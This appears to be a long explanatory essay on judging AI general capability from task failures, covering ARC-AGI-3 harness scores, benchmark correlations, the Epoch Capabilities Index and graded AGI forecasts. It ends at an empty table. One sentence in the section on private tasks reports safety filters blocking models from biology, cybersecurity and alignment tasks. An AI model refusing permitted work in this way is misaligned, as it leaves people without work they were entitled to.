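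Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or choose a suitable version of the task for each. An example of the second involves image-recognition programs that had to pick labels from a fixed list. They confidently gave patterns of visual noise absurd-looking labels such as "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". When people had to choose from such a list too, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

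Nine image-recognition networks could tell whether two shapes were touching, but did little better than guessing when asked whether two shapes were the same. The networks had only two answers to choose from, and blurred vision didn't explain the result, so Firestone concluded that this was probably a real difference in ability.

The distinction is easy to abuse because a system's defenders can always suggest another obstacle. A suspected obstacle should raise the 0.3 only a little until someone removes the obstacle and reruns the test.

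### What a fair test supplies

For professional work, a fair test gives the system roughly what a competent employee would have, including the usual tools and the background to the job. The form of the task matters too, since even a competent planner might fail if they had to submit a rota as a single line of code. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites research showing that extra demands can hide what a model can do.

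Testers also have to decide how much effort to allow. GPT-6 Astra has settings that control how much it reasons before answering, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its score at each setting. There are also two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to keep private reasoning and summarise long sessions.

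| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A tester who used only the standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score above 99%. Effort hardly changed the score when the adapter was used.

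The budget has to be large enough not to determine the result. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety chose spending limits that would not cut off too many projects. ARC Prize stops a model on any level where it has used five times as many moves as a typical person, which also keeps costs down. Even so, Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the set's 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The expense matters to an employer, but it doesn't make the model less able to play.

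A human baseline is useful only if the people worked under comparable conditions. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people, unlike algorithms, get tired over many trials, and that people can't set aside what they know about the world. Critics also tend to score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation".

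The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3's games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The number of moves a model has to match comes only from people who completed the level. Someone who took 100% to be the average person's score would have thought GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% hopeless, but OpenAI estimated the average tester's score at 48%.

### The case for each of Astra's scores

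ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player learns. On each level, it divides a typical person's number of moves by the model's and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

ARC Prize has good reasons to report the 62.7%. Every model gets the same simple interface, so no company gains from a setup tailored to its product. The prompt also tells the model that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so a capable player would write down whatever it would need later. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and Astra, which scored 62.7%, only partly could.

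The argument for 99.9% is that human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. A person who lost them after every move and had to rely on notes would probably have scored worse too. The adapter restores this memory using features that OpenAI offers to all its developers. With it, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The 99.9% score is therefore fairer for comparing Astra with people, while the 62.7% score is better for comparing it with other companies' models and is also some evidence of how well Astra keeps notes. A forecaster shouldn't count the two scores as a failure and a success that partly cancel out, because they come from one model playing the same games, and the difference between them already has an explanation.

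A near-perfect score doesn't show that Astra is general, either. Developers can prepare a system for this kind of game. In December, the team Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Competition entries run on a single graphics processor without internet access. If a system that isn't general had a 60% chance of passing, a pass would raise the forecaster's probability that Astra is general from 50% to only about 61%. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the real world often lacks both.

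### Does needing a special harness show a lack of generality?

A sceptic can object that a general system shouldn't need a special harness. People can start a new job without a team of engineers to arrange their memory. *ARC-AGI-3* likewise argues that a real AGI could take on unfamiliar work without "task-specific external handholding".

The objection holds for harnesses that contain part of the answer. The harness that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game left it at 0% on another, because its designers had worked out how to play only certain games. If every new job needs another harness like that, much of the generality comes from the people who build the harnesses, not from the model.

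The objection is much weaker against a general-purpose memory. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet sensibly rules out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts settings that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that every customer can use. A model using such settings is more like an employee who keeps notes than one who has a private tutor.

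Using a harness unchanged on work its makers never saw tests whether it is general. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an ordinary toolkit for building agents raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 99.95%, though this is a vendor's figure for its own product. If the same toolkit also helped with rotas and expense claims, it would be reasonable to treat the model and toolkit as one general system. The harness that Zhang and colleagues built for routing circuit boards would fail this test because its planning steps apply only to that job.

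Models have also begun to do some of the engineers' work. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, Astra wrote a navigation program for a maze game, then added programs for combat and moving guards. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that improving a harness automatically clearly helped on the public games. A system that builds what it needs for an unfamiliar job is showing generality, much as a person does by making a checklist.

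If people must build a new harness for each task, that counts against a system's present generality. It is weaker evidence about next year's system, because developers often build good harness ideas into their models. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a technique that outsiders used with GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

### From present ability to dates

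A fair failure can be strong evidence that today's system isn't general but weak evidence about when a general one will arrive. Suppose a forecaster thinks general AI is equally likely to arrive within three years or to take at least fifteen. A bad rota from today's system is likely in either case. If its probability is 0.8 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, seeing one lowers the chance of early arrival only from 50% to 47%.

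How long the failure lasts is more informative. The forecaster might give the failure a 60% chance of disappearing within a year if general AI is close, and a 20% chance if it is far off. If the failure did disappear within the year, the chance that general AI is close would rise to 75%. If it remained despite serious attempts to fix it, that chance would fall to about 33%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly by this measure. On the standard harness, OpenAI's leading model scored 0.2% in March. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5, and the next two models scored 7.8% in July and 62.7% in September. The standard harness is more useful than the adapter here because it keeps the conditions roughly the same. The squared scoring makes the improvement look more sudden than it was, since halving the number of moves can quadruple a level's score.

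By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the special setup, so the gap between harnesses had not closed. Although the failure had disappeared from the best models, smaller models were still failing, with Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring 2.82% in October.

Forecasters should be as careful with rates of progress as with single failures. The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, for example, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year, but over the final weeks of that period no model passed any of Epoch's own tasks. Benchmarks that models solve within six months attract more attention than tasks that stay unsolved. A list of tasks fixed in advance would avoid this problem. A single improvement in memory can also let models solve several benchmarks at once.

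In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi and Abram Demski, both researchers concerned with AI risk, debate the separate question of whether a fast rate will continue. Tsvi doubts that AGI is extremely likely within ten years, and asks why success at familiar tasks should lead to success at truly novel ones. Another participant argues that Demski can suggest a repair for each weakness critics name, but that there will be others nobody has thought of yet.

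Demski replies that AI developers can keep fixing weaknesses until none are left. They may not need to find them all themselves if AI becomes good enough at research to help with the rest. This is a good answer to the claim that hidden weaknesses make general AI impossible, but it leaves open how long the process will take. If each weakness becomes visible only after developers fix the one before, the work could take decades even if each fix is quick.

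One of Demski's examples is now out of date. Language models asked to prove a new theorem tended to produce a plausible argument with a basic logical error, and newer versions only made the error harder to spot. By November 2026, general models were producing new proofs that a computer had checked line by line. This supports Demski's view that a stubborn weakness can be overcome, at least where a proof checker can catch the errors.

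## Which tasks say most about general capability?

A task is the best evidence of general capability when a system without that capability would be very unlikely to pass it. Chess looked like such a task until Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching millions of positions a second. Systems without general capability have also passed most of the tasks that researchers have proposed since then. A varied sample of unfamiliar work is better evidence than any single task, though it costs much more to run.

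How much one task can show about others depends on how strongly performance on them is correlated across models. If the model that was best at mathematics were always best at everything else, almost any test would be enough to identify the most capable model.

### Do scores rise together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that all the tests drew on a single ability, which he called g. Researchers now use the term general factor for a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. In people, it typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

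The factor is stronger in language models. Krakauer found that it accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten tests. A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found about 66%. However, in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors rather than one among 29 models.

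Epoch AI calculated the correlation between the rankings of the same models on pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

These figures are partly an effect of time, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, which raises the correlations whatever the cause of the improvement. Krakauer therefore also looked at models released around the same time. On four tests, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun training models to reason at length. The drop might mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the later group contained only four models.

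A strong general factor doesn't show that any model is general, because it describes only how models differ from one another, not how good any of them is. Suppose three models score 20%, 50% and 80% on mathematics and 2%, 5% and 8% on making staff rotas. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, yet even the best model is almost useless at making rotas.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* compares two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. A failure at drawing up rotas suggests a broader weakness if the deep explanation is right,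 but it may show only that no developer paid to train that skill if the contingent one is.

The same analysis found a second, smaller pattern, which its title calls "Claudiness". Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Anthropic's. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. In May 2026 Claude models still did worse at mathematics than expected from their overall scores. The gap may have been narrowing, and was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026).

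### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index treats general capability as a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method so that they could compare models that had not taken the same tests. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

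A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope controls how quickly the score rises with capability. Software fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same formula. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

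The slope determines how much a failure reveals about general capability. Suppose one system's capability is 2 units below a task's difficulty and another's is 2 units above it, and the score is the chance of success on one attempt.

| Slope | Weaker system fails | Stronger system fails | How much likelier a failure is from the weaker one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 7.4 times |
| 0.25 | 62% | 38% | 1.6 times |

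At the lower slope, luck and other abilities affect the result so much that a failure hardly distinguishes the two systems.

Real slopes are smaller because the index uses smaller units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. If two models are a year apart at that rate, WeirdML's slope makes the older one 1.8 times as likely as the newer one to fail a task whose difficulty lies midway between them. With ARC-AGI's slope, the older model is 4.3 times as likely to fail.

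*A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test with a steep slope, whose questions are all about equally hard, separates models sharply but only near that level. Varying the difficulty widely covers a larger range, but it leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

Difficulty matters as much as slope. If the task given to the two systems in the table at slope 1 were 6 units harder, both would nearly always fail. A failure would be only 1.02 times as likely from the weaker system, but a success would be about 54 times as likely from the stronger one. If the task were instead 6 units easier than the original, a success would be almost no evidence of which system is stronger, and a failure would be about 54 times as likely from the weaker one.

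The formula measures a task's difficulty by how models score on it, not by how hard people find it. Ordinary people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than guess on graduate science questions, while many models have done the reverse. A staff rota that any ward manager could produce may therefore be a hard task on this scale, in which case failing at it is weak evidence of low capability. So the formula does not necessarily support sceptics who point to failures at work people find easy, or enthusiasts who point to proofs of famous conjectures.

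### What the index misses

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do, and chose one for simplicity. It predicts scores on other benchmarks fairly well. On those with more than 25 scores, the formula's predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

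Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software alongside its overall index. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics score of 170 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 170. At the recent pace of progress, the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores represents about five months.

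In November, the index was less useful for predicting how well models did office work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in the November *Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it, but Hong found the two models 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. One likely reason is the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suspect that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and they warn that benchmarks often lack realism and leave out much economically useful work.

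AlphaGo can't have a score on Epoch AI's index, because a model needs at least four benchmark results to be included. Epoch AI also says that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. That is reasonable for a measure of breadth, but it means the index can't show whether a narrow achievement is an early sign of general capability.

### Problems that were supposed to need general intelligence

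Computer scientists call a problem NP-complete when a fast way to solve it would also give a fast way to solve every other problem in a large class. In the 1980s the researcher Fanya Montalvo adapted the term to "AI-complete", meaning a problem that a machine could supposedly solve only by being generally intelligent. Popular candidates included understanding language and interpreting images.

By the late 2010s, programs that could do little except translate were good enough for everyday use, although a perfect translator might need to know almost everything people know. To put "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" into French, a translator has to choose a masculine or feminine word for "it", and so has to know which object is too big. Other sentences require some knowledge of law, cooking or jealousy. Such sentences help explain why people thought that translating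 well required general capability, but most sentences are easier.

The comparison with NP-complete problems also fails in the most important way, because a fast method for one NP-complete problem would provably work for them all, and nobody has proved anything similar about AI-complete problems. Calling a task AI-complete usually means that nobody has yet thought of a shortcut. Chess had this reputation before the term existed. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Eighteen years later, Deep Blue beat Kasparov, although it could only play chess.

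TsviBT (2023) argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that when a machine does something that seemed to need understanding, one explanation is that the task needed less general intelligence than people thought. TsviBT's example is a search engine, which can display a fine poem after a few keystrokes. That would look astonishing to someone who didn't know that a person had written the poem.

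Critics could use this explanation to dismiss every success, so they need to say beforehand what would change their minds. When pressed, TsviBT offered three signs: an AI system coming up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, doing insightful science by itself, or matching current language models after training on 1/300 as much data. These signs are useful because they are demanding and fairly specific. The proofs of 2026 don't necessarily meet the first, because a proof can settle a famous question without introducing an important new concept. TsviBT also foresaw that a developer could cheat on the third by training a small model on the internal workings of a large one and counting only the small model's data.

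### The employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed measuring progress in AI by the fraction of people's jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nilsson's lecture slides present this "employment test" beside the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The sample jobs include meeting planner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper.

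Ordinary professional work has several strengths as a test of general capability. It covers a huge range of abilities, employers already know what acceptable work looks like, and a system can't pass just by describing a job well, whether the job is roofing or anything else.

A society could pass Nilsson's employment test with thousands of separate machines, none of them general. R1 took over one part of a technician's job in 1980, and more programs like it would raise the fraction of jobs that machines can do without bringing general AI any closer. Nilsson saw this problem and argued for building systems that people could teach to do any of these jobs. The test is much more informative if the same system has to do all the jobs.

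Employers can also change a job so that it needs less ability, as restaurants did when they gave customers tablets to order from. The number of jobs that machines have taken over would lag behind AI capability, because costs, laws and habits delay adoption. The Remote Labor Index avoids that delay by testing AI on finished freelance projects, but freelance projects cover only a small part of what most people do at work.

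Testing AI on professional exams would be cheaper than testing it on jobs, but Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that the results can mislead because exam boards developed these tests to distinguish between people or to judge their fitness for a role. An accountancy exam doesn't check whether candidates can remember an instruction until next week, because almost everyone who passes can do so, but a language model that passes may not be able to.

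### Chollet's measure and the ARC tests

Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills has a mathematical form. Leaving out the weights that Chollet gives to different tasks and training histories, it is

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered, priors are the relevant knowledge its makers built in, and experience is the relevant information it gained from practice. Suppose two systems learn to make equally good rotas, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. If priors and experience add up to 0.5 for the first system and 5 for the second, dividing the difficulty by these totals gives scores of 1 and 0.1. The first system counts as ten times as intelligent on this task because its priors and experience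 add up to a tenth as much.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real model, so Chollet created a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects, and each uses a different rule, so memorising earlier answers should not help.

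The original test remained difficult for longer than most AI benchmarks. In 2020 the best competition entry solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet and colleagues released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025 and a set of games, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the games in September, depending on the harness.

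ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Chollet's definition than the puzzles are, because it measures how many moves a player needs. Astra at maximum effort, using the Provider Adapter, averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than machines even after machines could finish the games.

But the moves are only part of the experience in Chollet's formula. It also includes the relevant parts of the text Astra learned from and any similar games OpenAI had it practise, and ARC-AGI-3 counts neither. Astra may have learned each game efficiently because of an enormous amount of earlier training. A high score therefore shows that a system can adapt quickly to games of this kind, but not how efficiently it acquired that ability.

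ARC Prize has responded to each success by making a new test. This is consistent with its 2024 statement that AGI would have arrived when nobody could any longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On that view, the most informative result is how hard it has become to make the next version. The best models took about five years to beat the original test and about six months to beat ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize is now considering tests of self-improvement and open-ended innovation, but most people would find those hard too, so they would no longer measure the gap between ordinary people and AI that the series began with.

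### Canaries

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed looking for early warnings of major advances in AI, which they called canaries after the birds miners took underground because poisonous gas affected them before it affected people. Experts would name milestones on the way to an advance and draw arrows from each milestone to the others it would help bring about. A milestone with many arrows leading out of it is a candidate canary. One candidate was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that the system can later find and update.

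A canary is appealing because it could give warning before AI becomes able to do many separate tasks. If poor learning on the job is holding AI back in law, design and hospital administration, progress in flexible memory would matter more than a higher score in any one of those fields.

The method's weakness is that the arrows are experts' opinions. Anyone who had used the skill McCarthy identified, splitting the Go board into regions, as a canary would have had no warning of AlphaGo.

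It is also hard to design a test for an underlying ability. TsviBT suggested removing everything about angular momentum from a model's training data. It would be impressive if the model could then answer questions about the concept after a few examples and some time to think. Another commenter later predicted that reasoning models would soon manage something like this. TsviBT replied that the original example was underspecified, partly because it didn't say whether researchers should also remove the mathematics physicists now use to define angular momentum. The ability to form new concepts may still be a good early sign of general capability, but forecasters would need to agree on the experiment before anyone ran it.

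### New tasks from private work

Developers can't easily train a model on a task that exists only in a company's files. This makes private work an attractive source of tests, and it is one reason Hong and colleagues used Epoch's private work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) also uses newly written tasks. In its first results, published on 2 November, the best model scored only 12%.

No model led in every field. Claude Opus 5.5 was best at quantitative trading, circuit hardware and chip design, Gemini 4 Carbon at biology and software, and GPT-6 Astra at materials science and AI research. A buyer can learn a lot from these differences, which also show that one company's private work may favour one model.

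Nearly every model scored zero on the finance and law tasks, so those tasks can't yet show which models are better, for the same reason that the task 6 units harder couldn't separate the two systems. They would become very informative as soon as one model began to pass. Some failures in other fields had nothing to do with ability, because safety filters sometimes blocked Opus 5.5 and Astra from working on biology, cybersecurity and alignment tasks.

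Private tasks don't stay unfamiliar to models for long. Kan and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement on specialised benchmarks to startups that build practice environments for AI developers. If the same kind of company supplies both the benchmark and the practice environments, a model can become familiar with the type of task without seeing any of the actual questions.

### Five things to look for

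These proposals went wrong in different ways, and each problem suggests something to look for in a better task:

- The developers did not train the system for the task. Otherwise success may show only how much practice they paid for.
- It needs many abilities at once, so that a system can't pass by being exceptionally good at one.
- Some of its constraints are unstated, but the system can discover them by looking or asking. A complete list of rules lets a solver do most of the work.
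- No cheap specialised solution exists. R1, Calendly and the early translation programs all did useful work without being general.
- There is a clear human standard, set by people who worked under similar conditions.

The table applies these criteria to five tasks. The answers are judgements. Those about training refer to leading models in late 2026, except the one for Go, which refers to AlphaGo.

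| Task | Not trained for? | Many abilities? | Unstated constraints? | No cheap specialised solution? | Clear human standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | No, AlphaGo played millions of games | No | No | No | Yes, strong players' results |
| Proving a new theorem | Partly; the theorem is new but models practise proofs | Partly, mainly kinds of reasoning | Few | Partly; some fields have automatic provers | Yes, a valid proof |
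| Routing a circuit board | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the board has to work | No, autorouters exist | Yes, a board that works |
| Arranging a meeting | Partly | Yes, if the system must negotiate | Yes, people's preferences | Partly; a list of free times often suffices | Partly; people disagree about what is a good time |
| First month in an unfamiliar job | Yes, if the job is chosen well | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; supervisors can compare new starters |

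Theorem proving is better evidence of general capability than Go, mainly because the system can't have practised the particular theorem and because the best results of 2026 came from general models. It still mostly tests reasoning from complete statements. Meeting scheduling is better evidence than its modest reputation suggests, provided the assistant has to deal with people who haven't said what they want. Circuit board routing is now much weaker evidence of generality, since TopoR could complete a real board in 2017.

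The criteria affect successes and failures differently. If a simple specialised program can already do a task, success is less impressive, but failure can be more damning, because a capable agent should be able to find and use that program. An assistant that discovers unstated constraints by itself has shown an important ability, but missing them is weaker evidence of inability, because the assistant may never have had a chance to ask. This is one reason to allow questions in any test of ordinary work.

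A month in an unfamiliar job comes closest to meeting all five criteria. An employer could treat the system like any new employee and have someone mark its work alongside that of new human employees without knowing which was which. The change from the first week to the fourth would be as informative as the quality of the work at the end. A system that did excellent work on the first day but repeated its mistakes all month would have knowledge but little ability to learn, while one that started badly and caught up would be more like a good trainee.

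### One good task or many

Even a well-chosen job has peculiarities that can affect whether a system succeeds. A system might fail at a particular firm because the firm keeps its records as photographs, or succeed because the work happens to resemble programming. The argument for still relying on one excellent task is that a month of varied work already tests many abilities, and weak tests can add more noise than information.

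Failures on several tasks that each say little about capability can together be as informative as a failure on one that says a lot. At slope 0.25, a single failure was about 1.6 times as likely from the weaker of the two systems. If results are independent given each system's capability, four such failures are together 7.4 times as likely from the weaker system, the same as one failure at slope 1.

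Variety is what makes that condition more plausible. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate general capability from ten tasks. Each result also reflects things specific to the task, such as whether it involves reading diagrams. If the correlation between those extra influences is r, the ten tasks carry as much information as

10 / (1 + 9r)

independent ones. Ten circuit boards with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent tasks. Ten tasks from different occupations with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than five. Adding another 90 circuit boards would still leave the first group worth less than two.

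The main objection to a varied sample comes from the contingent explanation of benchmark scores. A developer with enough money could train a model on every occupation in the sample, and the model would pass without being able to learn an occupation the developer had left out. Epoch AI suggests testing for this by checking whether scores follow the general factor on an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual for it.

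Drawing the tasks at random after the developer has finished the model would reduce this problem. The organisers could start from a long list of occupations, including ones too poorly paid to attract training companies, and pick 20 jobs in 20 workplaces. GDPx, by contrast, leaves out fields where frontier models have less economic value. SemiAnalysis's choice makes sense if the aim is to track where AI will earn money, but a model's performance at jobs nobody thought worth training for reveals more about its general capability.

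Twenty one-month placements would still be slow and expensive, and the model might be out of date before the supervisors finished marking. A cheaper design would use many short tasks to identify broad weaknesses and a few long placements to test whether the system learns. The organisers should publish the tasks and the passing standard before the test begins. They should also keep the jobs that models already do well, which Epoch did not do with its chart task.

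## How have forecasts based on such failures turned out?

Forecasters who pointed to particular failures in 2025 mostly misjudged how long those failures would last. Their forecasts about jobs were more accurate, since AI has taken over jobs more slowly than many enthusiasts expected. Hardly any long-range forecast of AGI has reached its target date, so for now the reasoning behind these forecasts is easier to check than their accuracy.

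### No AGI by 2030 or 2032

Bouchard made two such forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum. In April 2025, Bouchard predicted that AGI would not exist or be close to existing on 1 January 2030. In October, Bouchard put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under one in a thousand. The table shows the status, as of late 2026, of the main failures Bouchard cited. The last row relies on *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026), a review of AI forecasts that found no large effects on GDP or employment.

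| Failure cited in 2025 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where every model scored below 5% in April | Over; ARC Prize reported 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Playing an unfamiliar video game | Over for the simple games in ARC-AGI-3, not for all games |
| Producing a new idea in mathematics or science | Over in mathematics |
| Using a computer competently | Much reduced |
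| Driving as flexibly as a person | Persists, though some cities have paid driverless rides |
| Visibly replacing workers or raising output | Persists |

A commenter predicted that models would soon find proofs by combing through published papers. Bouchard replied that this would count as a new idea if a model could do it from a simple request to read the literature and produce new proofs. A year later, most of OpenAI's October results came from one prompt to one agent.

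The end of these failures need not change such a confident forecast much. Suppose three of them were independent, and each was three times as likely to have ended by now if AGI is coming by 2032 as if it isn't. Together they would raise a probability of 0.1% to only about 2.6%. The forecast was weak because it started at 0.1%, based partly on failures that were gone within 18 months.

Bouchard's strongest remaining point is that people learn from far fewer examples than machines do. One critic answered that machines could automate all human labour without learning so efficiently, and gave Waymo's cars as an example. Bouchard replied that if a routine job like driving still required restricted areas and human support staff, then automating science and management must be further off. Self-driving cars still have those limits, but AI succeeded at mathematics before overcoming them, so the assumption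 that routine jobs are easier for machines than intellectual ones was wrong.

### The bear case

*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), published on the forum LessWrong in March, forecast that language models would become useful tools but not AGI, and that somebody would probably find a different approach to AGI in the 2030s. Ruthenis gave three main reasons: models lost track during long chains of reasoning, training would improve them mainly where answers were easy to check, and they needed so much help from engineers that they probably weren't really general.

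The mathematics of 2026 fits the second reason, since a computer can check a proof. Ruthenis had also made an exception in case AI solved mathematics, saying the consequences would then be hard to predict. The prediction that models would fail outside the tasks they were trained on has held up less well. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly, although nobody can automatically check whether a client will like an animation. Part of the prediction survives, because developers may have trained their models on similar projects and Epoch's tests still found the models weak at judgement.

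Ruthenis also wrongly expected rival views to lose most of their plausibility by the end of 2025. But the main forecast, that AGI will need a different approach, won't be settled for years.

A similar forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, drew on a programmer's experience of models failing at real coding work. It predicted that at the end of 2027 AI would still be unable, except by accident, to tell new and funny jokes, write clever prose, have great business ideas, invent popular products or make important scientific breakthroughs. One of the people behind AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, replied that most of these predictions were more likely than not to hold, though AI might already be able to tell such jokes. If mathematics counts as science, the prediction about scientific breakthroughs has already failed, more than a year before the end of 2027.

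### Forecasts that expected too much

The opposite mistake is to see an impressive result and expect machines to take over the related jobs, as Hinton did with radiology. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. Three of the four misses were about work: Hinton's, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. The fourth was Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A selection of the most prominent predictions will include many bad ones, so the 20% success rate isn't a fair estimate for optimists in general.

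Amodei's forecast was wrong mostly about timing and scope. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He later said that this had happened at Anthropic and several companies it worked with, though not everywhere. He had also said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how the parts should fit together, so his forecast about code, even if correct, did not imply that programmers would lose their jobs.

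AI 2027 came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and its detailed predictions are easier to score. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, which they later revised to 75%. At 65%, progress that was expected to take two years takes just over three. Their score for how much AI was speeding up AI research was only 17%, mainly because they had overestimated how useful it already was in early 2025. Enthusiasts usually make the same mistake about AI at work, and these forecasters made it despite knowing the field well. They underestimated revenue, however. Their scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion.

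### A birthday party and a wedding

In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave AI an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. This is a better test than a list of past failures because she chose the tasks in advance and included ordinary ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores in August.

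| Field | Easier task | Result | Harder task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
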